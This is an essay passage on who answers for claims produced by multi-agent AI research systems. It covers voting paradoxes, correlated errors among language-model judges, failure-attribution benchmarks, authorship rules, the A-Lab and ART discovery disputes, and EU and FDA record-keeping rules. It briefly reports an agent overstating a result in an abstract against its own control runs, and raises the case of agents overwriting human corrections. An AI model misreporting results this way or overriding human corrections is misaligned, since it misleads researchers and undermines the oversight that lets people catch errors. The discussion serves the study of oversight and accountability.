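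*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes the same pattern on a small scale. A reviewer reran five AI-written drafts and reproduced the reported numbers every time, but four of the drafts still needed a major revision, mostly because of what they concluded from the numbers. In one, an agent reported that adding text embeddings (numerical representations of text) had improved a model's predictions, although its own control runs, with shuffled embeddings or different random seeds, had changed the results just as much. Before seeing any results, the agent had written a rule for when to qualify such a claim, but it didn't apply the rule in the draft's abstract. The reviewer could point to the rule and the control runs, and the agent changed its main result to say that the study had not established that the embeddings improved predictions. Errors of interpretation are much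 easier to demonstrate when the criteria for a positive result are recorded in advance.

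## Tracing a shared belief to its source among many agents

An average Kosmos run includes about 200 agent runs, most of which have ended by the time the report appears. If the report states that Protein P falls with age, it isn't obvious who or what believes this. Some philosophers hold that a group believes something when most of its members do. Others hold that a group believes whatever it has committed itself to, as when a committee adopts a policy that few of its members would have chosen alone. The second view fits AI systems better because a research system acts on the entries in its shared record, even those that no current agent has judged for itself.

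### A vote that contradicts itself

Suppose three agents have to decide whether loss of P slows repair in old mice. They agree to accept this if and only if P falls with age and cells without P repair damage slowly.

| | P falls with age | Cells without P repair slowly | Both, so loss of P slows repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 3 | No | Yes | No |
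| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agent is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects what follows from them. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. In 2002 they proved that no voting rule can always avoid it if the rule allows any consistent set of individual views, counts all voters equally and decides every proposition in the same way, using only the votes on that proposition. A system that stored all three majority results might plan a treatment or decide against it, depending on which results an agent retrieved.

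The agents could vote only on the premises and derive the conclusion from the results. The system would then believe that loss of P slows repair, although two of its three agents reject this. This conclusion is the easiest to trace because it depends on two premises, and each premise depends on recorded votes. If notebook 14 turns out to be faulty, the agents can vote again on whether P falls with age, and software can update the conclusion. But someone has to decide which statements count as premises, and a different choice could change the outcome.

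If the agents vote only on the conclusion, the system rejects it without an agreed reason, because Agent 2 doubts the claim about repair and Agent 3 doubts the decline. Suppose a new experiment then shows that cells without P do repair slowly. This removes Agent 2's objection, so the result should flip, but no one could tell that from a record of one vote for and two against.

Letting one agent make the final decision avoids the contradiction as long as that agent is consistent. The record then shows the single step that settled the question. However, the answer depends on which agent decides, and that agent's written explanation may not show whether it considered the others at all.

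Voting on premises can also be more accurate than voting directly on the conclusion. Suppose both premises are true and each of three agents judges each premise correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others. A majority then gets any one premise right 90% of the time and both right 80% of the time. In a direct vote, each agent accepts the conclusion if it accepts both premises, which happens 64% of the time, so a majority accepts the conclusion 70% of the time. If one premise is false, voting on premises does slightly worse, wrongly accepting the conclusion 9% of the time instead of 7%.

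### Why agreement can be weak evidence

That calculation assumes that the agents' errors are independent. If they tend to make the same mistakes, each extra vote adds less. For *n* judges whose errors have a correlation of *r*, the effective number of independent judges is

*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

The formula is based on the variance of the judges' average error. If each judge's errors have variance σ², the average over *n* independent judges has variance σ²/*n*. If the judges' errors have correlation *r*, the variance of the average is σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*, and *n*ₑ is the number of independent judges that would give the same variance. Ten judges with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent judges. Even a thousand would be equivalent to fewer than two, because *n*ₑ can't exceed 1/*r*.

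The formula assumes that all judges are equally error-prone and that every pair has the same correlation. It also describes the average error, so it doesn't directly give the chance that a majority is right.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured *r* for nine language models from seven companies. For each of 1,000 sentence pairs, the models judged whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models counted as about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

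Kohli counted the majority answer of 100 people as correct, so some of these errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. But on the pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine models still counted as only 2.7. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and judging sentences is very different from judging a biological analysis.

Choosing models from different companies helped very little. The average correlation was 0.44 for two models from the same company and 0.39 for two from different companies. The most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies. Asking the models to reason in writing before answering made their errors more alike.

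Shared errors also distort audits in which one model grades another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a judge model overrates models less accurate than itself, particularly those from the same company, because it marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer. It underrates more accurate models because it marks their correct answers as wrong when its own answer is wrong.

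Agents in a research system may be even less independent than Kohli's judges, because they read the same memory store. Having one agent rerun the code behind an entry and another look for measurements from other laboratories would be more informative than asking ten agents whether they agree with it. Both would record their verdicts before seeing anyone else's.

Some systems treat agreement among agents as verification. Long writes in one place that AI-Supervisor marks an item as verified only after an empirical test, and in another that corroboration by several agents is enough. If the second description is right, a 0 in AI-Supervisor's record could simply be the result of a mistake that several agents shared.

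### Finding the agent and the step

When a shared result turns out to be wrong, someone has to find out where the error began. Researchers call this failure attribution, which means identifying the responsible agent and step from the log of a failed run. The name comes from the 2025 benchmark Who&When, for which people labelled the responsible agent and step in 184 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Of these runs, 126 come from systems assembled by an algorithm, and their logs average 9 steps. The other 58 come from hand-crafted systems, and their logs average 29 steps.

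The step to find is the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, write this as

*t*\* = min{*t* : *Z*(τₜ) = 1}

where τₜ is the run that results from correcting step *t* and letting the system continue, and *Z* is 1 if that run succeeds.

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. One agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12. At step 16, a second agent compared the table with another ranking but left out *Demon Slayer*, which was in the table. At step 19, the system answered that the rankings shared five films, when they shared six. The decisive error was the omission at step 16, three steps before the wrong answer first appeared.

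Their system, DeFA, looks for such chains. A language model works out which steps used the results of which earlier ones, lists suspicious steps, and follows their causes and effects through this graph. It then judges which correction would have saved the run. Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, also build a graph, and a second agent uses it to work backwards while checking each link against the log. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, present TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failures that includes everything each agent received as input. These are among the best results so far:

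| Benchmark | Method | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, all runs | Deng and colleagues | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Who&When, algorithm-generated | Bakish and colleagues | 71.2% | 55.2% |
| Who&When, hand-crafted | Bakish and colleagues | 63.8% | 29.3% |
| TraceElephant, with the correct answer supplied | Chen and colleagues | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Who&When Pro, sample of text runs | Deng and colleagues | 85.4% | 80.3% |

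Identifying the exact step that caused a failure is much harder than identifying the agent responsible, especially in longer logs. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports higher scores on hand-crafted runs from simply asking frontier models. Claude Opus 5 named the right agent 82.1% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.8 named the right step 39.3% of the time. These percentages are consistent with a test set of only 28 runs. If so, 39.3% is 11 runs, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 24% to 58%.

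DeFA used the same language model for the 80.3% in the last row as for its 52.7%, so the difference comes from the benchmark. *Who&When Pro* creates its 12,326 failures by replaying the beginning of a successful run and then injecting an error. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the benchmark's single-agent runs because attribution on them is nearly saturated.

Injected errors can leave traces that have little to do with the mistake. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple word-based classifier that judges each step of an agent's reasoning separately. In the two Who&When Pro systems that record reasoning, it found the faulty step in 95% and 100% of runs. In one of these systems, the recorded reasoning stopped at the injected error. Language models trained on its labels scored nearly 100%, but lost 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers added ordinary reasoning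 after the error. Models without this training lost at most nine points. DeFA doesn't train its models on the labels either, so its score may be genuine, but it is still weak evidence of how well DeFA finds errors that weren't injected.

Some failures have no decisive step. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) examines customer-service agents that failed without reporting an error. Replay confirmed a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures. In most of the others, the agent gave up while it could still have finished the task, and by convention the label marks the point where it gave up. A rule that always picks the last step therefore matched the label 67% to 96% of the time. On the failures where replay confirmed a decisive step, the rule did little better than chance.

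### Where the methods break

The simplest method is to give a language model the whole log and ask which step caused the failure. In Deng and colleagues' tests on Who&When, this found the exact step in 17.9% of runs but came within three steps in 68.5%. The point where a failure becomes visible is easier to notice than the point where it began. The layout of the log also affects accuracy. When Bakish and colleagues grouped consecutive steps by the same agent, Claude Sonnet 4's step accuracy on the algorithm-generated runs rose from 20.6% to 48.4%, while Claude Opus 5's rose by only 2.4 points.

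Who&When records what agents wrote but not everything they were given, and Chen and colleagues estimate that this makes at least 21% of its cases impossible to attribute reliably. When they removed the inputs and system descriptions from their own logs, step accuracy fell from 30% to 17%.

In stepwise search, a model reads the log from the start and checks at each step whether the decisive error has occurred. A single false alarm ends the search too early. If the model wrongly flags 3% of good steps, it has only a 41% chance of reaching an error at step 30. In binary search, the model chooses which half of the log contains the error, then splits that half and chooses again until one step is left. This takes about seven choices for 120 steps, but if each choice is right 90% of the time, all seven are right only 48% of the time. Both methods also have trouble with an early mistake that looks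 reasonable until its effects appear.

Replay directly tests whether a suspected step caused a failure. A researcher restores the system to its state before the step, replaces the step with a correct one and lets the run continue. But agents behave somewhat randomly, so a rerun may succeed by luck. If 30% of reruns succeed with no correction at all, a researcher who replaces ten irrelevant steps, one per rerun, has a 97% chance of seeing at least one success. Researchers can account for this by repeating each replay and comparing the results with uncorrected reruns, but this takes more runs. In Chen and colleagues' tests, replay raised average step accuracy only from 30.3% to 33.3%.

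Other methods use a model's activations as it processes the log. Zheng and colleagues trained probes on the activations of small models, and the probes found the faulty step more often than the same models did when asked. On algorithm-generated runs, the probe for Qwen 7B found the step 47.6% of the time, compared with at most 14.3% when the model was asked. Jin and colleagues trained a separate network on such activations and reported the best step accuracy among the methods they compared on four benchmarks. Both approaches need labelled failures for training and access to a model's internals.

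A more basic obstacle for scientific findings is that these methods start from a run already known to have failed, and replay also needs a way to tell whether the corrected run succeeded. Nothing in a log marks "P falls with age" as a failure. If an agent reruns notebook 14 with a different treatment of missing values and the decline disappears, someone still has to decide which analysis is right.

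### Causing an error and answering for it

Suppose an analysis agent writes the code that reads missing values as zeros, and a verifier agent approves it. Correcting either step would have prevented the false result. Under Who&When's definition, the analysis agent is at fault because its step was the earlier of the two. Chen and colleagues blame the verifier, because the system could still have recovered until the verifier missed the error.

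Both verdicts fit the same log and the same chain of causes. They differ because Chen and colleagues also consider what each agent was supposed to do, which the system's designers decided. If the verifier had been told to check only the code's formatting, the blame would return to the analysis agent, even if every step of the run had been identical.

A developer can use either verdict to decide what to repair, but neither establishes who is accountable for the false claim, because an agent that caused an error cannot be made to bear the consequences.

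## Who answers for the findings

Suppose a research group publishes the 40% figure from notebook 14, and another laboratory shows it is wrong. Asking who is responsible could then mean several things.

Causal responsibility concerns whose action or omission made a difference to the outcome. The agent that wrote the faulty code is causally responsible, and so is any checker who could have caught the mistake. Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame. Someone normally deserves blame only if they could have acted differently and knew, or should have known, what might happen. Legal responsibility depends on what a law or contract specifies. It can fall on someone who did nothing wrong, such as a manufacturer whose product injures a customer despite every precaution.

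The duty to explain and correct a claim can fall on a blameless person too. For example, if the scientist who ran a study has retired, the current head of the laboratory has the data and has to answer letters about the study.

### How blame can miss everyone or hit the wrong person

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". People normally hold an operator responsible for a machine only if the operator can predict and control what it does. But a machine that learns can behave in ways neither its manufacturer nor its operator could have predicted. Blaming either of them then seems unfair, and blaming the machine achieves nothing.

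The gap is narrower than it looks, because people can expect errors without being able to predict each one. Nobody in the group could have known that notebook 14 would read missing values as zeros. But about a fifth of the Kosmos statements that experts checked were wrong, so anyone who publishes 100 such claims unchecked should expect about 20 errors. That person has taken a known risk and can deserve blame for it. By this reasoning, developers could avoid blame by never measuring their error rates, unless people also blame them for not measuring.

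Responsibility can also get lost when many people each have a little control over a result. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson, writing about public officials, called this the problem of many hands. Suppose five people handle the 40% figure before publication, and each has an independent 30% chance of noticing the error. Together they have an 83% chance of catching it (1 − 0.7⁵), much better than any one of them alone. If they all miss it, each can truthfully say that their own check was likely to miss it, so nobody feels responsible.

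Blame can also fall on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a human operator a "moral crumple zone" when they take the blame for the failure of an automated system they could barely control. This protects the system and its makers, as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. A reviewer who has half an hour to approve 100 claims is in this position, and an investigator will find the reviewer's signature long before finding out who set the deadline.

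### Papers that no author can vouch for

Scientists faced a version of this problem before AI. In 1985 the philosopher John Hardwig discussed a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it. He concluded that researchers in such fields have to rely on each other's competence and honesty, because none of them can check all of the work.

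The philosophers Winsberg, Huebner and Kukla argued in 2014 that when research is spread across many sites and specialties, it is unclear whether anyone can answer for the paper as a whole. People in different places make small methodological choices, such as how to treat doubtful data. These choices depend partly on which mistakes each person considers worse, and nobody can reconstruct them all afterwards.

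Agents change who can answer for a finding, even though authors already sign papers they can't fully check. A reader who doubts a number in the 99-author paper can, at least in principle, find the physicist who calculated it, who can explain the choices behind it and has a reputation to protect. A number in a Kosmos report traces back to an agent run that has ended. The notebook shows what the code did, but if the reader asks a model why, the answer comes from a new run and may be a guess.

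### Authors who answer for everything

One way to close the gap is to make scientists who use agents answer for whatever they publish. In *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, a review in *Frontiers in Genetics*, Pennock (2026) argues that agents can't be authors because no one can hold them morally responsible for their contributions. Pennock also objects to calling agents scientists, and says the people who use them must oversee them carefully, disclose accurately what they did, and address questions from other scientists and the public.

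Journals already have similar rules. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) requires every author to have contributed substantially, helped write or revise the paper, approved the final version, and agreed to be accountable for all aspects of the work. Since 2023 it has also told journals not to list chatbots as authors, because a chatbot can't be responsible for a paper's accuracy and integrity. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, takes the same position and adds that an AI tool can't declare a conflict of interest.

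The best argument for this approach is that it always identifies someone who is responsible. Authors accept the duty by signing, so they are responsible for an error whether or not they could have predicted it. The person who can still decide not to publish also has a reason to check the findings.

The objection to holding authors responsible for the findings is that they may have no realistic way to check them. A Kosmos run executes tens of thousands of lines of code, and the developer may know of a weakness that the author has never heard of. If the author takes all the blame, they answer for errors they had little power to prevent, and the developer has less reason to fix the weakness.

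Defenders can reply that nobody has to publish 100 claims. An author who has checked ten can publish only those, or say which ones they checked. This is a good answer for the head of a laboratory, who can wait, but a worse one for a doctoral student whose supervisor expects a paper by the end of the month.

ICMJE also expects each author to know which co-authors are responsible for which other parts, but no co-author is responsible for the parts that agents produced. Authorship rules also cover only papers. A false claim in a knowledge state can steer months of experiments, or a company's choice of drug, without appearing in a paper that someone signs.

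### Responsibility that follows control

King assigns responsibility more widely, according to control, knowledge and the ability to prevent harm, from the developer of a system to the publisher of its findings. A responsibility map would record who has each of these. One reason to include developers is King's warning that AI scientists could "automate error". If a widely used system mishandles missing values, many laboratories will publish similar mistakes, and each will see only its own. The developer is in the best position to notice the pattern and can fix the fault for everyone.

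Here is a sample map for the false 40% figure. In this invented case, the data file came with a note that blank cells mean missing measurements. The developer had seen an agent misread blanks in an earlier study but had not warned users.

| Party | What they controlled | What they knew | What they have to do now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the research system | The automatic checks on the agents' code | Agents had misread blanks before | Add a check and warn all users |
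| Group that supplied the data | The file and its documentation | Blanks mean missing, as the note explains | Answer questions about the file |
| Scientist who ran the system and submitted the paper | The objective, and the decision to publish | Such reports contain many errors | Explain the error, correct the paper and notify anyone who used the figure |
| Reviewer in the laboratory | Approval of the report | Only what the report contained | State what the review covered |
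| Head of the laboratory | The reviewer's deadline | 100 claims in half an hour | Give reviewers enough time |
| Journal | Acceptance and correction notices | Nothing about the code, because it never asked for it | Publish the correction and start asking for code |

The agents have no row because none of them can take on a duty. Their part in causing the error belongs in the system's log.

The reviewer approved the false claim but deserves little of the blame, since they had 18 seconds per claim and no notebook. The reviewer would deserve more blame with a full day and the notebook open. The developer deserves much of the blame for keeping quiet about a known problem, although the developer would not appear in any authorship rule.

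Some of the facts in such a map could come from the system's own records. Yin and colleagues want logs to show who or what accepted each claim, and to record every human approval, pause and change of plan as a separate event. They expect such a log to expose failures such as an agent overwriting a person's correction in a later step. A record of that would clear the person who made the correction. But no log of a run shows what the developer knew beforehand. That information is in bug reports and emails, which the developer controls.

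A map can also reproduce the problem of many hands if it lists six parties and each can blame another. To prevent this, it should name one person who has the duty to explain and correct the error, even if several share the blame. In the example, that person is the scientist who submitted the paper, who is also responsible under the authorship rules, so the two approaches are compatible. Readers can use the rules to find out whom to write to, and the map to see who else has to change something so that the error doesn't happen again.

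The parties should agree on a map of responsibilities before the run starts, because after an error each has an interest in a version that favours it. Even then, a large developer could offer terms that assign all responsibility to the user, and a small laboratory might have to accept them. A court may also ignore the map.

### Credit for agents, but no liability

Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, want institutions to treat AI "as an epistemic actor rather than a mere instrument", that is, as a participant in producing knowledge. They do not think current systems fully deserve the label yet. Some of these researchers built Denario, a multi-agent research system. They describe a possible division of labour in which one agent proposes models, another criticises them, another tests them against data, and a controller coordinates the rest.

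Under the proposal, people would keep authorship and all moral and legal responsibility, even though agents could do much of the proposing, criticising and testing, and discovery itself may become partly machine-driven. The proposal also suggests new ways to record what agents contributed, modelled on the lists of contributor roles that journals already use. People would still decide which questions matter and what a result means. A person would also have to give explicit, logged authorisation for any physical experiment that an AI system initiates, any irreversible intervention, and any release of an agent that can modify itself.

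Jimenez and colleagues largely agree with Pennock on accountability, even though they use the term "AI scientists" that the review rejects. They disagree with him about how to describe the agents' work and how much individual authors can do. If a system chose the hypothesis, wrote the code and interpreted the output, calling it an instrument hides something readers need to know to judge the paper. Jimenez and colleagues also doubt that disclosure by authors is enough, since it is currently voluntary and nobody can enforce it. They suggest that papers could come with code that others can rerun and a machine-readable record of provenance, and that journals could check code, statistics and citations automatically.

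The risk of their vocabulary, however, is that calling a system an actor makes it easier for authors to write that "the system concluded" something and for readers to stop looking for a person. When checks shift from authors to institutions, it is also unclear from the recommendations who answers for a false claim that passes a journal's automatic check. Under current rules it would still be the authors, who could reasonably complain that they had relied on the check.

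### Who corrected the A-Lab claims

In November 2023, Nathan Szymanski, Gerbrand Ceder and colleagues reported in *Nature* that A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, had made 41 new inorganic compounds from a list of 58 targets in 17 days. Software planned the recipes, and robots mixed and heated the powders. Machine-learning models then identified the products from their X-ray diffraction patterns.

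Chemists including Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop re-examined the patterns and concluded in 2024 that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They thought about two thirds of the products A-Lab had counted as successes were probably known disordered compounds, in which different elements share the same positions at random. The predictions A-Lab used assumed that each element has its own position, which made a known disordered compound look like a new ordered one. The chemists also considered the automated analysis of the patterns unreliable.

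In a public reply, Ceder, who led the project, accepted that a person could analyse the patterns better than the software had, but defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory can do. Yin and colleagues write that claims about novelty and yield in this work required "later correction or dispute", and cite a 2026 publication by Szymanski and colleagues. So the original authors appear to have made the correction themselves, more than two years after the paper came out.

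The authorship rules worked here, though slowly. The critics knew whom to address, and those people replied. But A-Lab is an easy case because the authors had also built the system. They knew the assumptions in its software and could change them. If another laboratory had bought the same software and published results from it, its scientists might not have known about the assumption, and correcting their paper would not have changed the software. A responsibility map would be more useful in that situation.

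It is less clear that automatic checks by journals would have helped, because the critics distrusted automated analysis, among other things. The critics knew how often such compounds are disordered, and they had no duty to check the work.

### The discovery by 950 agents

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (23 September 2026) announced that Claude had "autonomously discovered" a system in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. The system, which the company calls ART, consists of a reverse transcriptase (an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA), a partner gene, and a long series of DNA repeats laid out like those of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a widely used gene-editing tool.

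*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes a search in which scientists gave AI agents one brief, to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. The search ran for 21.5 hours and 949 agent sessions without human input. One agent carried out each task and another reviewed it, and the agents filed 19 reports for people to read. The agent that found ART noticed repeats while reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme. It counted them, compared them with known systems and searched the literature before filing its report.

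This case has an unusually good record of what caused what. The technical report by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, uses the session transcripts to show that Claude recognised the repeats by examining the sequence directly. It has six authors, all people at Anthropic, and names two as contacts, so a reader who doubts the finding knows whom to ask, as the authorship rules require.

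People still disagree about who made the discovery. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), the company's post limits its scientists' involvement to the initial prompt and the laboratory work. But the technical report describes a second phase in which its authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said more modestly that the discovery was mostly but not entirely Claude's. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, pointed out that four of the technical report's six authors are senior molecular biologists. He considers AI systems like Claude very good at routine work when experts direct them.

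Others question whether noticing a pattern counts as a discovery. In a widely shared post, the biologist Lucas Harrington wrote that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that the chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed the post. By Harrington's standard, nobody has discovered ART yet, because its function is unknown and the technical report doesn't show that the enzyme is active.

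*Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, by the philosophers Duede and Friedman, considers a different objection, that an AI system can't be a discoverer because it lacks capacities such as awareness of its own reasoning or broad understanding. They argue that discovery doesn't require such capacities. If they are right, Claude could have discovered the pattern while six people answer for the paper, which is roughly how Anthropic has divided credit and responsibility. But unlike a laboratory praising its microscope, Anthropic benefits commercially from the claim that Claude made a discovery, because it sells access to Claude.

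The most serious dispute is about priority. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says his team had studied the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team had published none of this but had regularly used Claude for code and manuscripts. Bot Mutiny reports that Rodríguez Mestre worried the information had been used to train later models. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work on ART, that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its molecular biology team has no access to them.

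These accounts don't necessarily conflict. Mestre's team may have noticed the repeats first, and Claude may have found them independently, since an agent that searches the literature can't find unpublished work. Mestre told CNN that he isn't accusing Anthropic of deliberately taking his research and can't show that it did. He finds it more plausible that the search drew on more prior knowledge and human direction than the term "autonomous discovery" suggests. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, said many researchers know about these systems.

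The six authors can answer questions about the repeats and the experiments, but if their team has no access to user transcripts, they can't establish from their own records whether Mestre's work reached the model. Other people at Anthropic control the training data and know what is in it, so the company has a duty to explain that part. A responsibility map would have listed someone there before the announcement.

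If their dates are reliable, Mestre's drafts could let an outsider determine who noticed the repeats first, but not whether Claude learned from the drafts. Checking that would require access to Anthropic's training records, and so far the public has only the company's statement.

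## Rules and institutions for audit and correction

Neither a journal nor a rival laboratory can force Anthropic to open the training records that might help settle the dispute over ART. Regulators in some fields do have that kind of power, such as drug inspectors, who can demand to see who changed a laboratory record and when. But few such rules cover AI systems that do research, and much of what people call AI auditing is still a voluntary commitment or an untested proposal.

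### Logging and oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act became law in August 2024. Its requirements for logging and human oversight apply only to "high-risk" systems. According to the National Law Review, these include systems used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure (Annex III), as well as AI built into products already covered by safety law, such as medical devices (Annex I).

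As of December 2026, no company has to meet these duties yet. An amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), attributes the postponement to delays in technical standards and national supervision.

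Once the duties apply, companies that develop high-risk AI systems will have to build them to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under the legal text in the European Commission's *Article 12*, the logs must cover events that help identify risks or major modifications and monitor the system in use. Organisations that use the systems must keep the logs for at least six months, according to BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*.

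Developers must also make human oversight possible. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its outputs and stop it. A meaningful check needs this information and power to intervene, among other things. But the article sets no minimum review time, so a person with 18 seconds per claim could have every ability it requires.

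The Act is stricter about identifying people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control, and the log must include the identities of those who checked. The record for Protein P doesn't include the name of anyone who checked the claim, and a similar rule for research would fill that gap.

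National authorities will do most of the enforcement, but the EU's AI Office will supervise most systems that come from the same company or corporate group as their underlying general-purpose model. The Office can request information, inspect premises, impose fines and order a system off the market. myctrl.tools' *Human Oversight* gives the penalty for breaching the oversight duty as €15 million or 3% of global turnover. A recall removes the system, but the EU AI Act has no matching procedure for withdrawing claims the system has already produced.

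It is also unclear how much of a knowledge state the logs would capture. Article 12 doesn't mention memory, so a developer might record that an agent queried a database but not that it then changed a stored claim. An authority could object if the change created a risk. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that typical logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls aren't enough, because many failures come from how people and AI systems divide the work and how people exercise oversight. For instance, a log may show that a reviewer clicked "approve" but not whether they had opened notebook 14.

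### The exemption for scientific research

Most research systems will probably never have to meet these duties. Article 2(6) of the Act, reproduced by ETO AGORA, exempts AI systems and models, including their output, if they were developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The exemption is meant to respect the freedom of science and avoid undermining research, according to Recital 25, as quoted by artificialintelligenceact.eu.

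OpenScientist would very likely qualify. Kosmos may also qualify because its purpose is research, even though Edison is a company. A general-purpose model such as Claude doesn't qualify, since people use it for many things besides research, but a research system built on it might.

Even if the exemption ended, a system like Kosmos wouldn't have to keep logs just because it produces scientific claims, since scientific research isn't one of the high-risk uses in Annex III.

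Suppose a company relies on the false 40% figure to design a blood test for Protein P, and sells the test with AI software that interprets the results. That software is probably a high-risk medical device, so the company has to log how the software operates, but those logs begin with the first blood sample. If the test misleads doctors, an authority can have it recalled, but the Act doesn't require anyone to log the research run that produced the 40% figure.

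There is a good case for exempting early research, since scientists have to explore many wrong ideas and a small laboratory can't treat each one as a product. The case is weaker once another organisation acts on a claim. Lawmakers could keep the exemption for exploration and require a record only for claims that a company uses to design a high-risk product.

### Drug regulation

Drug companies already have to let inspectors examine their electronic records. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces the oldest of the relevant US rules, 21 CFR Part 11, which dates from 1997. Regulators have since drafted guidance specifically for AI.

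| Rule | Status | What the company records | What can follow from a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| US 21 CFR Part 11 | In force | Who created, changed or deleted a required record, and when | A warning letter, or rejection of the data |
| EU Annex 11 on computerised systems | In use since 2011, under revision | Changes to manufacturing data, with reasons | Inspection findings, or suspension of a manufacturing licence |
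| FDA credibility framework for AI models | Draft since January 2025 | How it tested a model for a particular use, and the results | The FDA may not rely on the model's output |
| EU Annex 22 on AI in manufacturing | Draft | Intended use, test data, performance and changes | None until the EU adopts it |

In all four cases, the drug company is accountable and government officials can examine the record. The two EU annexes belong to a guide on good manufacturing practice. The guide helps companies meet their binding duties, which come from EU legislation (IntuitionLabs, 2026). The EU's proposed revision would lengthen Annex 11 from 5 pages to 19, according to Clinical Leader (2025).

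An audit trail is good for exposing altered data. If a technician typed a zero into an empty cell, the trail would record both values, the technician's name and the time. But the mistake in notebook 14 left the data file unchanged, so the trail would not show it. Companies must also validate the software they use for required records. This works well for a program that stays the same, but an agent that writes new code for each analysis would need a new check each time.

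These rules also apply too late to catch most errors in a research system. They cover records that regulations require or that a company submits to the FDA. An early search for drug targets usually produces neither, so a company could work on Protein P for months before any inspector had a right to see the records behind that choice.

The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) proposes a seven-step framework for companies that use AI to produce evidence about a drug. The company defines the question and the model's role (its "context of use"), assesses the risk, plans tests, carries them out, documents the results and decides whether the model is good enough for that role. *AI in drug development* (Craven, 2025) explains that the assessment depends on the context of use. For example, a model might predict which patients in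 a trial can safely go home without monitoring. A mistake could be fatal if the model makes that decision alone, so the company has to test it thoroughly. The model needs less testing if doctors also examine every patient, because it then has less influence on the decision.

The FDA's draft guidance explicitly excludes drug discovery, the stage at which companies are most likely to use a system like Kosmos. It isn't binding, and *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on AI Model Credibility* (Vaibhavi M., 2026) still described it as a draft in September 2026.

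Annex 22 is even narrower. According to cgmptrend's *Annex 22* (2025), it covers only models that stay fixed after deployment and always give the same output for the same input. An agent that learns from its own notes meets neither condition. Manufacturers still face limits on using such agents, because under the draft text they should keep generative AI out of critical tasks and have qualified people check its output elsewhere. This approach can work in a factory, where a process should stay the same, but a research system has to change its beliefs to be useful.

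European officials have finished reviewing the public comments on Annex 22, GMP Publishing reports. They planned to send a final text to the European Commission in the last quarter of 2026, though Scilife cautions that this is a target, not an adoption date. In November, Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* still described Annex 22 as a draft.

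### The White House accord

In the United States, the most prominent recent commitments are voluntary. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Reuters reported in December 2026, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027.

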